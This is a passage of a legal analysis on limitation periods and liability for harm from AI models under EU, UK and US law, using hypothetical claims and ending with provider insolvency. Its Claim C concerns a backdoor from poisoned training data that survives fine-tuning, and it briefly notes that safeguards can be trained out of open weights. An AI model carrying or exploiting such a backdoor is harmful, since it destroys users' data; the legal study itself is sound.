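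Claim B appears to fail because the exception refers to a latent injury, and the patient was visibly ill in 2030. Only the defect in V1 stayed hidden until 2038. The German bill's explanatory notes also describe the exception as covering symptoms that emerge late. The result is harsh, because the ten-year period ended on 1 March 2037 even though the three-year period never started, since the patient had no reason to know about the defect. The patient's lawyer could argue that an injury remains latent until someone can recognise its cause, but this stretches the wording a good deal.

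The patient may still have a claim based on fault, because the directive leaves national negligence law in place. In Germany, claims for bodily injury can remain open for up to 30 years after the act that caused the harm. If the patient learned the facts in 2038, the ordinary German limitation period would run until 31 December 2041. But the patient would need to show that the provider had been careless, which the directive does not require.

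The ten years can also run out while a claimant is suing the wrong company. In an earlier vaccine case, *Aventis Pasteur v OB* (2009), a child's lawyers first sued the manufacturer's British distributor and turned to the French manufacturer only after the ten years had passed. The Court of Justice held that national rules generally could not allow a new defendant to be substituted after that point, except for a parent company that had itself decided when its wholly owned subsidiary put the product into circulation. A patient who knows only the name of a hospital's prescribing app could easily make the same mistake.

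### When a modified model gets a new ten years

The family in Claim C loses its files in April 2038. The three-year period would allow it to sue until at least April 2041, but the expiry period ends much sooner. Destroyed data is not a personal injury, so the 25-year exception does not apply. Whether the claim is in time therefore depends on when the ten-year expiry period began.

A new ten-year period begins if somebody makes a *substantial modification*, a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. The period runs from the day the modified product becomes available. V2 became available on 1 June 2028, so the family's deadline for suing its maker is 1 June 2038, less than two months after the loss. A smaller update does not change the original deadline.

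Fine-tuning will not always count as a substantial modification. Courts must first apply any threshold in the safety rules for that kind of product. If there is none, the directive requires that the change alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, alter the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The second firm fine-tuned V1 for a narrower purpose, which might satisfy the first requirement, but a narrower model may be no more dangerous than the original.

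If V2 failed this test, the family could argue that it was a separate product from the start, developed by the second firm with V1 as a component. V2's release date would then still be 1 June 2028. If a court rejected this argument too and treated V2 as an updated V1, the family's right to compensation would have ended on 1 March 2037, before the family had suffered any loss.

V1's provider can argue more simply that its own ten years ended thirteen months before the loss. This would be a strong defence under the 1985 directive, which counted from the day "the producer" put the product into circulation. The new directive counts from the day "the defective product which caused the damage" reached the market or, for a modified product, from its release after the change, without specifying who must release it. The family could argue that the product that destroyed its files was V2, and that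 the ten years for a provider that licensed its weights for modification also run from V2's release.

The provider could reply that this would let other firms prolong its liability indefinitely. Someone who modified the weights in 2036 could keep the provider liable until 2046, although the expiry period is meant to let manufacturers know when their liability ends. The wording gives some support to the family and the purpose gives some to the provider, and no court has yet had to choose between them. V1's provider can probably no longer be held liable, but the family should sue both companies before 1 June 2038.

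Suing only V2's maker would be risky. Under the directive, the ten-year limit does not apply if the claimant has started proceedings against "an economic operator" that can be held liable. One could read this as also preserving claims against the other companies. The German bill refers more narrowly to proceedings against "the debtor", which suggests that a claimant must sue each company in time.

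### When a hosted service reaches the market

These calculations treat V1 as a product with one release date. Under the directive, a product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The German government confirms in its notes that software accessed through the cloud counts as a product, so a provider can place a model on the market without giving anyone a copy.

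For physical goods, each individual item normally has its own deadline. The deadline for a car sold in 2030 is 2040, even if the first car of that design was sold in 2027. A hosted model has no individual items, so a court has to decide what counts as the product.

Suppose a company launched a health app in 2025 and switched it to model V1 in 2027. If the whole app is the product, the old directive applies and the ten-year period for claims ends in 2035, unless the switch was a substantial modification. If each model version is a separate product, V1's period ends in 2037, or as late as 2052 if the injury is slow to appear.

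Under the directive, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification if it meets the usual test, and a new ten-year period then starts when the change is made. A company that replaces its model every sixteen months might therefore restart the period each time. But it might never restart it if the company foresaw such replacements in its first risk assessment and the applicable safety rules set no stricter threshold. A broadly written assessment from 2027 could thus leave customers less time to sue in the 2040s.

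Keeping control of a service does not by itself extend the ten-year deadline. A provider that can still update its product is liable for defects that its updates introduce. But if a minor update in the ninth year introduces a dangerous error, the original deadline still applies, and users have about a year to sue. If the injury is slow to appear, the 25-year exception could again apply.

| Claim | Ordinary deadline under the directive | Likely position |
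|---|---|---|
| A: kidney damage shows in 2039 | 1 March 2037 | Open until 1 March 2052, if the patient sues within three years of knowing the facts |
| B: defect found in 2038 | 1 March 2037 | Appears to have ended; a fault-based claim may survive |
| C: against V2's maker | 1 June 2038 | Open for less than two months after the loss |
| C: against V1's provider | 1 March 2037, or 1 June 2038 if V2's release date counts | Probably ended, but open to argument |
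| D: a company's financial loss | None | Only national contract or negligence law applies |

### The United Kingdom

Britain based its Consumer Protection Act 1987 on the old EU directive and kept it after leaving the EU. In England and Wales, a claimant must sue within three years of the damage or of learning the relevant facts, and in any case within ten years of the date the defendant supplied the product. Courts can excuse some late personal injury claims, but they cannot extend the ten-year limit, even for injuries that are slow to appear. The patients in Claims A and B would both lose their rights under the Act in 2037.

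In England and Wales, a personal injury claim for negligence has no absolute cut-off. The claimant has three years to sue, starting when they know of a significant injury, who caused it and what act or omission was responsible. If the patient in Claim B first learned of the link with V1 in 2038, the claim could remain open until 2041. A claim for purely financial loss, like Claim D, has an outer limit of fifteen years from the careless act.

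In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up a review of product liability that includes digital products and AI. Britain does not have to copy the EU's 25-year exception, but unless it adopts something similar, patients in Dover and Calais who followed the same advice from the same model will have different deadlines for claims that do not depend on fault.

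### The United States

Time limits in American product cases come mainly from state law. Most states have some form of *discovery rule*, which delays the start of the limitation period until the injured person knew or should have known certain facts. Some also have a statute of repose. The dates below assume that an AI model is a "product" for these purposes, which courts have not settled.

California allows two years for a personal injury claim and has no general statute of repose for products. Its Supreme Court considered a case similar to Claim B in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005). A patient fell ill after stomach surgery and sued the surgeon, then learned from the surgeon's testimony that a surgical stapler might have been faulty. The court held that the time limit for suing the stapler's manufacturer did not start until the patient had reason to suspect the product. In California,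 the patient in Claim B could likewise argue that the two years began in 2038.

Tennessee sets an absolute deadline of ten years after the product is first bought for use. It makes exceptions for asbestos and silicone breast implants, but has no general exception for injuries that develop slowly. Claim A would expire by 2038, before any symptoms appear. If the law requires a product to have an expiry date, the deadline can come sooner, one year after that date. No law requires an expiry date on an AI model, so announcing V1's retirement should not bring the deadline forward.

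In Texas, a claimant must sue within fifteen years of the defendant's sale of the product. The limit does not apply if the exposure took place within those fifteen years but the resulting disease showed no noticeable symptoms until after they ended. Claim A would not need this exception because the symptoms appear about twelve years after V1's release, but the patient would still have to meet the separate two-year limitation period. Paying for access to a hosted model may not count as a "sale".

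The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would give claimants a federal deadline of four years from discovery. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

A federal discovery rule does not automatically override state cut-offs. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a federal environmental law that delayed the start of state limitation periods did not displace state statutes of repose. North Carolina's ten-year limit therefore still applied to people who had discovered contaminated water much later. A new federal AI law would have its own deadline for claims under it, but the ruling suggests that state cut-offs could still bar claims under state law unless Congress clearly overrode them.

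#### The Michigan fraud-detection case

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* shows that whether a claim is in time can depend on which event starts the period. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, often without human review. The agency then recovered money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated fraud findings and found that about 93% were wrong.

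Three of those accused brought a claim against the agency in 2015, on behalf of a larger group. Because they were suing the state, they had only six months from the event behind their claim. The Michigan Court of Appeals counted from the notices telling them of the fraud findings, which made all three too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed most of that decision. The claimants said the agency had taken their property without a fair procedure, so the court counted the six months from when the agency took the property. Two of them were in time, and the third was late because the agency had first taken money more than six months before the claim.

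The case continued on other questions, and in 2022 the same court allowed the claimants to seek money damages for the breach of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

Under the 2019 ruling, the period began with the loss whether or not the person understood its cause, so the ruling did not create a discovery rule. It also concerned a public agency, and courts outside Michigan do not have to follow it. But its reasoning would help the company in Claim D, because V1 wrote the faulty procedure by July 2028 and the company lost nothing until 2033. A six-year period counted from the faulty output would end at most about a year and a half after the loss, while one counted from the loss would last until 2039.

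### Whether the cut-off should be absolute

The usual argument for an absolute limit starts with the loss of evidence. Witnesses die and companies throw away records, so a manufacturer may be unable to defend a product it sold decades ago. This is a serious problem where liability does not depend on fault, because the manufacturer cannot win simply by showing that it was careful.

This argument applies only partly to retired models. If the weights survive, an investigator could run an exact copy of V1 in 2050 and rely less on people's memories of how it behaved. But the copy would not show what the patient typed or which standing instructions the hospital used, so a court could still lack essential evidence. If the provider deletes V1 as soon as the ten years are over, it will also have caused the very loss of evidence that the argument relies on.

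Insurance is a stronger reason for a final date. An insurer has to set aside money for claims that may still arrive, and without a final date it cannot stop doing so for an old product. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* praises the March 2026 ruling partly because it keeps liability insurable. Linklaters is a law firm with large corporate clients, but the problem it describes is real. A small AI company may be unable to buy insurance for liabilities that never end.

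The argument about changing standards is weaker. Courts already judge a product by the safety people could expect when it reached the market or left the manufacturer's control, and a later, better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Hindsight may still influence a judge in 2050 who assesses a model from 2027. A cut-off protects the provider from that risk, but it also protects a provider whose model was plainly defective by the standards of 2027.

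The main argument on the other side comes from asbestos cases, because the cancers asbestos causes often take several decades to appear. In *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a worker last exposed in 1978 and diagnosed with cancer in 2004. Swiss law had barred the claim ten years after the exposure, long before the worker could have known about the illness. The court held that this violated the right of access to a court, and Switzerland later extended its limit for personal injuries to twenty years.

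The Court of Justice took a different view of the EU's ten-year limit. Its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, thought the limit could deny people with slow-developing illnesses access to a court, but the judges upheld it. The two rulings may be compatible because the EU directive offers a claim without proof of fault in addition to whatever national law provides. A patient who loses that claim may still have one in negligence, unless national law sets a short cut-off for that too.

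The EU has since accepted the asbestos argument for injuries that are slow to appear, but Claim B shows that its exception is too narrow. Neither patient could have sued within the usual time limit. The patient in Claim A has until 2052 to sue because the illness was hidden, while the patient in Claim B can no longer sue because only the defect was hidden. Extending the 25-year limit to injuries whose cause nobody could reasonably have discovered would add claims, but providers and their insurers already have to plan for 25 years of injury claims.

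The objection to allowing claims decades later is that many people are ill for unknown reasons, and some would blame an old model on thin evidence. A legislature could address this by requiring claimants to prove that the defect could not have been discovered within the first ten years. The case for such a long period is weaker for lost files and purely financial losses, since the harm is usually less serious and people can insure against some of it or keep backups.

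A more modest reform would count the ten years from a version's retirement instead of its release. For V1, this would move the ordinary deadline only from 1 March 2037 to 15 July 2038. The family in Claim C would gain about three months to sue V1's provider after losing its files. The patient in Claim B would benefit only if the defect came to light early enough in 2038 for them to file a claim before mid-July.

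## Working out who in the supply chain is liable

Claimants who are still within the time limit must decide whom to sue. In Claim A, the candidates could include the provider that developed V1, the hospital that built it into prescribing software, a cloud company that resold access and the doctor who signed the prescription. The European Union's new product liability directive makes some of these parties liable even if they were careful, and leaves the others to national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in October 2025 (*Three Ceilings*, 2026).

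### The provider

Article 8(1) of the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the damage the product causes. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on a system somebody else developed. The patient in Claim A can therefore sue V1's provider despite having had no contract with it.

The provider might reply that V1 only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In the *Krone* case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

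Claim A is uncomfortably similar to the newspaper case. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expects AI companies to argue that a wrong answer is mere information, but points out that the newspaper case was much simpler. A newspaper prints the same text for everyone, while V1 calculates a dose from what the user enters. The new directive also expressly covers AI systems, and it would do little for people harmed by language models if courts accepted that argument for every wrong answer. The patient probably has the better argument, though no court has yet ruled on the question.

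A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. One is that the defect probably arose after release, but this defence fails if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. This defence would not help in Claim A because V1's weights contained the fault from the start. Under Article 13, the provider would still owe the victim full compensation even if a stranger had poisoned V1's training data.

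### The firm that fine-tuned the model

The family in Claim C would first claim against V2's maker, which is a manufacturer in the ordinary sense because it developed V2 and presumably sells it under its own name. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it builds into its product, so V2's maker cannot defeat the claim by showing that the backdoor came from V1.

V1's provider may also be liable if V1 is a component of V2. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. V2 was developed from V1's weights, which seems to meet this definition even though the weights can't be removed from V2. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, and the backdoor meets both conditions. The provider could avoid liability by proving that V2's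 design or its maker's instructions caused the defect, but nothing in Claim C suggests this.

A court could instead treat V2 as a modified V1. Under Article 8(2), a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that courts should borrow the test for a substantial modification from the EU's AI Act. Courts would consider whether the change created new risks and how much computing power it took, with a third of the amount used for the original training as a guide. Hacker and Holweg regard minor fine-tuning as generally insubstantial unless it uses biased or risky data. They think distillation produces a new model.

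V2's narrow fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the compute used to train V1, so the answer would depend on risk. Other researchers doubt that the existing tests suit AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's official guidance on modified software was written for separate updates and patches, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says it is uncertain when a change creates a new model.

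If the provider licensed V1 for fine-tuning, Article 8(2) may not apply to V2's maker. The article covers modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control, and the directive's definition of control includes consenting to a modification. V2's maker would still be liable as V2's developer, but it could lose a defence available to firms that become manufacturers through Article 8(2), which escape liability if they prove that the defect relates to a part they did not change. A firm that trained a small LoRA add-on could point to V1's unchanged weights as such a part, but a firm that retrained all the weights could not.

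### When several firms are liable

If V1's provider and V2's maker are both liable, the family can claim the full amount from either under Article 12. The firm that pays can then try to recover some or all of the money from the other under Article 14 and national law. Neither firm can use a contract to limit what it owes the family, but they can agree on who bears the cost in the end.

The directive specifically allows a firm that builds a small company's software into its product to waive its right to recover money from that company. Bertuzzi warns that large AI companies may ask for the same waiver in their licences. A small firm that fine-tuned a much larger company's model could then have to pay for a defect it did not create and had little chance of finding.

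Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the cost by running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, its maker is responsible. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is responsible. If the modification made an existing risk worse, both are responsible. This could work well in Claim C once investigators know the trigger, provided a copy of V1 still exists.

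Delay makes it harder for V2's maker to recover its money. By April 2038, the provider's ten-year liability period has probably ended, and Article 14 allows recovery only from other firms that are liable under the directive. It is unclear whether a firm whose liability has expired still counts as liable. V2's maker would be much safer if the licence required the provider to compensate it for defects already present in V1, however late they appear.

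### Deployers, importers and resellers

A hospital that buys finished prescribing software and only uses it is not liable under the directive. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it develops the software around V1 for its own use, or if it has another firm build the software and puts its own name on it. V1 is then a component, and the patient can sue both the hospital and V1's provider.

A hospital that only uses the software may still be negligent under national law, for instance if it ignored warnings. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory search terms. Drawing on this ruling, Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar duties to deployers of language models. If the hospital in Claim A learned in 2031 that V1 had recommended excessive doses and did not contact its patients, it would be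 in a much worse legal position than a hospital that never found out.

When the provider is based outside the EU, the importer and the provider's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside it. A hosted model may have no importer, because an American company that sells access directly to Europeans puts the model on the EU market itself. The representative is therefore more useful to a claimant. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who appears to fit the directive's definition.

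A cloud company that resells V1 is normally a distributor, and the patient can claim against it only if no liable company based in the EU can be found. The patient must first ask the reseller to name such a company or its own supplier. If the reseller cannot do so within a month, it becomes liable. A reseller that has thrown away its 2028 contracts by 2041 could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a model it neither made nor changed. The same rule covers an online marketplace that gives consumers the impression that it supplies the product.

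### Publishers of free weights

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university had published V1's weights for anyone to use and change, it would normally owe the family in Claim C nothing under the directive. V2's maker would be liable for the backdoor instead, because it built the free model into a commercial product.

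Companies that publish model weights cannot easily rely on the EU Product Liability Directive's exclusion for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A release can be commercial even if it is free of charge. For example, the directive applies if users provide personal data in exchange and the company uses it for more than improving security or compatibility. Courts will have to decide whether giving weights away to attract customers to paid services is also commercial. Some open-weight licences restrict what users may do, so models released under them may not count as free and open-source software.

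### The professional who relied on the advice

The directive does not cover services such as medical care, so a patient usually has to show that the doctor was negligent. US courts have also long shielded physicians, accountants and other professionals from liability without fault (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*).

In Claim A, the doctor's liability would depend on whether a reasonably careful doctor in 2028 would have noticed the error. Almost any doctor should question a dose ten times too high, but V1's was only slightly too high. A doctor who renewed the prescription in 2033 might have less excuse, having had several years of test results to look at. Even if the doctor was careless, the provider's liability to the patient stays the same. The patient's own carelessness, such as ignoring a doctor's warning, can reduce the compensation.

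The company in Claim D cannot use the directive, and its own manager approved V1's faulty procedure. It can therefore seek compensation only from the provider, whose contract may limit the amount.

### What changes when the provider retires a version

Retirement matters because two of the directive's rules depend on how long the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard of safety can depend on when the product left the manufacturer's control. The *development-risk defence* frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. That knowledge can include what emerged while the manufacturer still controlled the product, so the longer the provider controls V1, the more later discoveries can count against it.

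#### Whether control ends with the service

A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another firm. The law firm Freshfields concludes that software makers must in effect keep up with current safety standards. While V1 is online, its provider clearly has control. After 15 July 2028, the provider still has the weights and could correct them, but no customer uses V1 on its service.

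A provider's control over a model probably ends when the service shuts down, because updating a model that nobody can use would protect no one. If control lasted as long as the provider kept a copy, a provider could limit its liability by deleting the weights. But the directive refers to the *ability* to supply updates, and a claimant could argue that a provider that can put V1 back online still has that ability.

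The date on which the provider's control ends may differ between copies of a model. If a cloud company keeps V1 running until 2029 and the provider can still send it corrected weights, the provider controls that service until 2029. The provider cannot update V2, the fine-tuned version, unless the licence or the technical arrangements allow it. Consenting to the fine-tuning may give the provider control over that change, but it hardly gives it control over everything V2's maker does in the next ten years.

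If control ends with the service, a provider gains a legal advantage by retiring a model early. Suppose that in 2030 researchers publish a test that would have exposed a hidden fault in V1. A provider that retired V1 in 2028 could argue that the test came too late, while a provider that kept the same model online until 2031 could not. This advantage is unlikely to change much in practice, because providers already retire versions quickly for commercial reasons. Retirement also protects new users, and it does not excuse a defect that the provider could have found at release.

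More worryingly, the directive gives the provider little reason to keep looking for faults after retirement or to warn people who used V1. Negligence law partly fills this gap. German courts expect manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Sharkey notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, includes a duty to warn after sale about substantial risks that the seller knows or should know about. In Claim A, a warning in 2031 might have led a doctor to lower the dose before the damage became serious.

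#### A backdoor that nobody could find

In Claim C, V1's provider would argue that no test available in 2028 could have found the backdoor. Under the directive, the court would judge this defence by the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, not by what the provider knew. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors cannot be detected from a model's answers would help only a little, because the provider also had the weights and the training data. If a few hundred poisoned web pages caused the backdoor, the provider would have to prove that no expert could have found it by examining those pages.

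Even that might not be enough. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to show which. The court rejected the development-risk defence because the danger was already known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded and injured a child.

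Researchers had described lasting backdoors in language models by 2024, so the family could argue that V1's provider took a known risk. The provider could answer that only some bags of blood were infected, whereas every copy of V1 had the same flaw, and that nobody had reason to suspect this particular model. The family seems to have the better case, because the court held the blood supplier liable even though a hospital could not tell which bag was infected. A provider that cannot tell which of its models has a backdoor is in much the same position.

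V2's maker would find the defence even harder to use. If it can still update V2 in 2038, a court can consider detection methods invented since 2028. The court could therefore find that V2's maker could have discovered the backdoor even though V1's provider could not.

The directive lets manufacturers use the development-risk defence even when the defect comes from software or a modification within their control. Product Law Perspective (2026) says otherwise, but it misapplies exceptions that cover only the separate defence that the defect arose after release. But a country can exclude the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to notify the Commission of existing exclusions they want to keep. They can also introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

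### How American courts treat AI

American product liability law traditionally covers physical goods and not services, but courts have recently been willing to apply it to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let almost all her claims against the company, its founders and Google go ahead, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, an account from the mother's side by the Center for Humane Technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

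Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes one such chatbot claim, in which the court treated the chatbot as a product where the harm came from its design, such as a lack of safeguards, but not where it came from ideas or expression. In Claim A, the patient should therefore criticise V1's design, for example its failure to check doses against standard limits, and not just the sentence with the wrong dose. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a similar case already in court, in which a Florida pastor blames inaccurate advice from ChatGPT for a delay in getting care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism.

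The largest group of private cases is in California, where a Superior Court judge ordered courts to handle them together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) counts twelve. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in the same month as the order. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general.

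No ruling in the California cases appears to have settled whether ChatGPT is a product. Claimants can also win by proving negligence, which doesn't require ChatGPT to be one. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms.

Sharkey argues that the developer of an underlying model can be liable as the maker of a defective component, which would cover V1's backdoor. She also infers from *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) that AI developers may be liable for dangers that others add to their models. The Supreme Court held in that case that manufacturers who had supplied the US Navy with asbestos-free equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. But the ruling concerned maritime law and equipment that *required* the dangerous part. V1 works without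 fine-tuning, which weakens the comparison.

### Two American proposals

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill it wants states to adopt. The bill covers only powerful general-purpose models that could cause serious harm without human control.

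| | Senate bill | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for liability | Careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect | The state's existing product law, with added factors such as testing and safeguards |
| Original developer | Liable on any of these grounds | A manufacturer, even if another developer built on its model |
| Deployer | Liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it | Jointly liable if its conduct was a legally sufficient cause of the harm |
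| Change that can release the original developer | One it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, which changes the system's purpose, use or design | One it could not reasonably foresee, which materially changes the model and causes the harm |
| Older models | Covered, even if the harm came before the law | Covered if the harm comes after the law takes effect |

Under the Senate bill, a claimant who challenges a model's design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A claimant who alleges inadequate warnings must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. That would be difficult in Claim C if nobody could have found the backdoor. The family would do better to argue that V1 was unreasonably dangerous, because the developer would then be liable even if it took every possible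 care.

V2's maker would probably not count as a deployer that made a substantial modification, because the provider had authorised the fine-tuning. V2's maker would still be liable as a developer, since it produced V2. The Senate bill also counts financial injury as harm, but it lets only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers sue, so the company apparently could not bring Claim D itself.

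The model bill makes it harder for the original developer to escape liability. Routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial alteration, and the developer must prove that an exception applies. The bill also voids contracts that make another firm in the chain cover the developer's liability. V1's provider and V2's maker could therefore both be liable to the family if their models are powerful enough to fall under the bill, though V2's maker might argue that its narrower model is not powerful enough.

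For late harms, much depends on the model bill's definition of the "value chain". It excludes anyone whose contribution was so remote from the harm, in time or function, that no reasonable judge or jury could find it a proximate cause (one close enough for legal responsibility). The provider would certainly rely on the eleven years between V1's release and the loss of the family's files. The family could reply that the backdoor did not change in those years and caused the loss directly. In Claim A, the patient could argue that the kidney damage began soon after the advice in 2028, even though symptoms did not appear until 2039.

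The exclusion is narrow, because a claim that no reasonable jury could accept would fail anyway. But because it mentions time, defendants may argue that delay alone is a reason to exclude a claim. Under the model bill, courts also consider closeness in time when they divide the cost among defendants, so V2's maker could pay more for V1's backdoor simply because the backdoor stayed hidden. It would be fairer for courts to consider only how directly each firm's work led to the harm, and leave the passage of time to the ordinary deadlines for suing.

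### Whether long liability would discourage open release

The main objection to such rules is that they could discourage companies from publishing weights. A publisher cannot recall downloaded copies or supervise the people who change them. If it might have to pay in 2038 for what a stranger did to its model in 2036, it may prefer to keep the weights private. Bertuzzi quotes a similar complaint about the EU directive from Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, who says its idea of control does not reflect how software develops and how people use it. The directive partly addresses this objection by exempting non-commercial open-source software so as not to hamper research and innovation.

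The objection is strongest against the model bill. Under the bill, a change to an AI model does not release the developer from liability if the developer should have known that publishing the weights would make the change possible. It is well known that people can train the safeguards out of a downloadable model, so the developer could remain liable for harm that the original safeguards would have prevented.

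Supporters of broad liability reply that the original developer is best placed to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute argues that firms further down the chain have limited ability to test a model or add safeguards. This is convincing for a fault in the original weights, which a small firm may have no means of finding, but less so for a change made years later, when the developer may not know that the modified model exists.

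Claim C is often the wrong example for the objection, because the family's loss comes from a backdoor that V1 already had. Making the provider pay for that loss does not make it responsible for another firm's change. Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the two models offers a sensible dividing line, with the original developer answering for faults its own model already shows and the modifier for those it adds. Some companies might still keep their weights private for fear of hidden faults. Nobody seems to have measured how many would, but a company with that fear has good reason to test more before it publishes.

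## Securing payment when the provider is insolvent

Even if a court holds V1's provider liable in 2041, the patient in Claim A may receive nothing because the provider ran out of money years earlier. If we assume a provider has a 4% chance of failing each year, it has a 61% chance of surviving the 12 years between V1's release and the patient's first symptoms, and a 36% chance of surviving 25 years, the longest period in which the EU directive allows a claim. Young companies may do worse. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, analysts expect a sustained wave of failures among AI startups that spend much more than they earn.

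### Claims that nobody has made yet

Insolvency law divides what is left of a company among those it owes. Lenders with security over particular assets usually take the proceeds of those assets first. The costs of the proceedings come next, along with some protected debts such as unpaid wages. Injured people are normally ordinary creditors, who share whatever remains with suppliers and customers. If an AI company has borrowed against its computers and model weights, very little may be left for ordinary creditors.

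People can share in an insolvent provider's money only if they file claims before the money is distributed. Suppose V1's provider becomes insolvent in 2032. The patient in Claim A feels well, and the patient in Claim B is ill but has no reason to suspect V1. The family in Claim C still has its files, and the company in Claim D has not yet followed the faulty procedure. None of them files a claim, so the other creditors receive all the money.

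If the provider closes for good, later claimants have nobody to collect from. If it reorganises under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, it can stay in business and receive a *discharge*, a court order that cancels its earlier debts, which can include debts for injuries that have not yet appeared. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), a customer bought building materials containing asbestos in 1977, the shop filed for bankruptcy in 1997, and the customer fell ill about nine years later. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where many large companies file, held that such a claim exists from the time of exposure. It did not decide whether a discharge could fairly bind somebody who had no meaningful notice of the bankruptcy.

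Under that test, the patient in Claim A already has a claim in 2032, because V1 gave the advice in 2028. A discharge could therefore cancel that claim seven years before the first symptom. The family in Claim C would be better off if it started using V2 after the bankruptcy, since it would then have had no claim to cancel.

A bankruptcy discharge does not necessarily protect the company's insurer. The law firm Proskauer explains that courts let claimants sue a reorganised company "in name only", to establish liability and collect from its insurance. But most policies require the company to pay the first part of a loss itself. A court must then decide whether access to the insurance justifies imposing that cost on a company that was meant to get a fresh start.

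### When a buyer takes the model but not the debts

An insolvent company often sells its models and other assets to a buyer that does not want to take on the company's debts. US bankruptcy courts can approve such a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims. Buyers pay more on these terms, which helps existing creditors, who share the proceeds. Someone injured later gets none of the money and may also be unable to sue the buyer.

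Character.ai, the chatbot company that settled the Florida case in January 2026, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs.

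In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai proposed to sell or license substantially all its assets free of earlier claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes two planned sales. Disney is to pay $20 million for some assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC is to buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Neither sale is final, and the court will consider both on 7 and 8 December.

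The buyer was incorporated one day before Character.ai named it as the opening bidder. The judge made Character.ai reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

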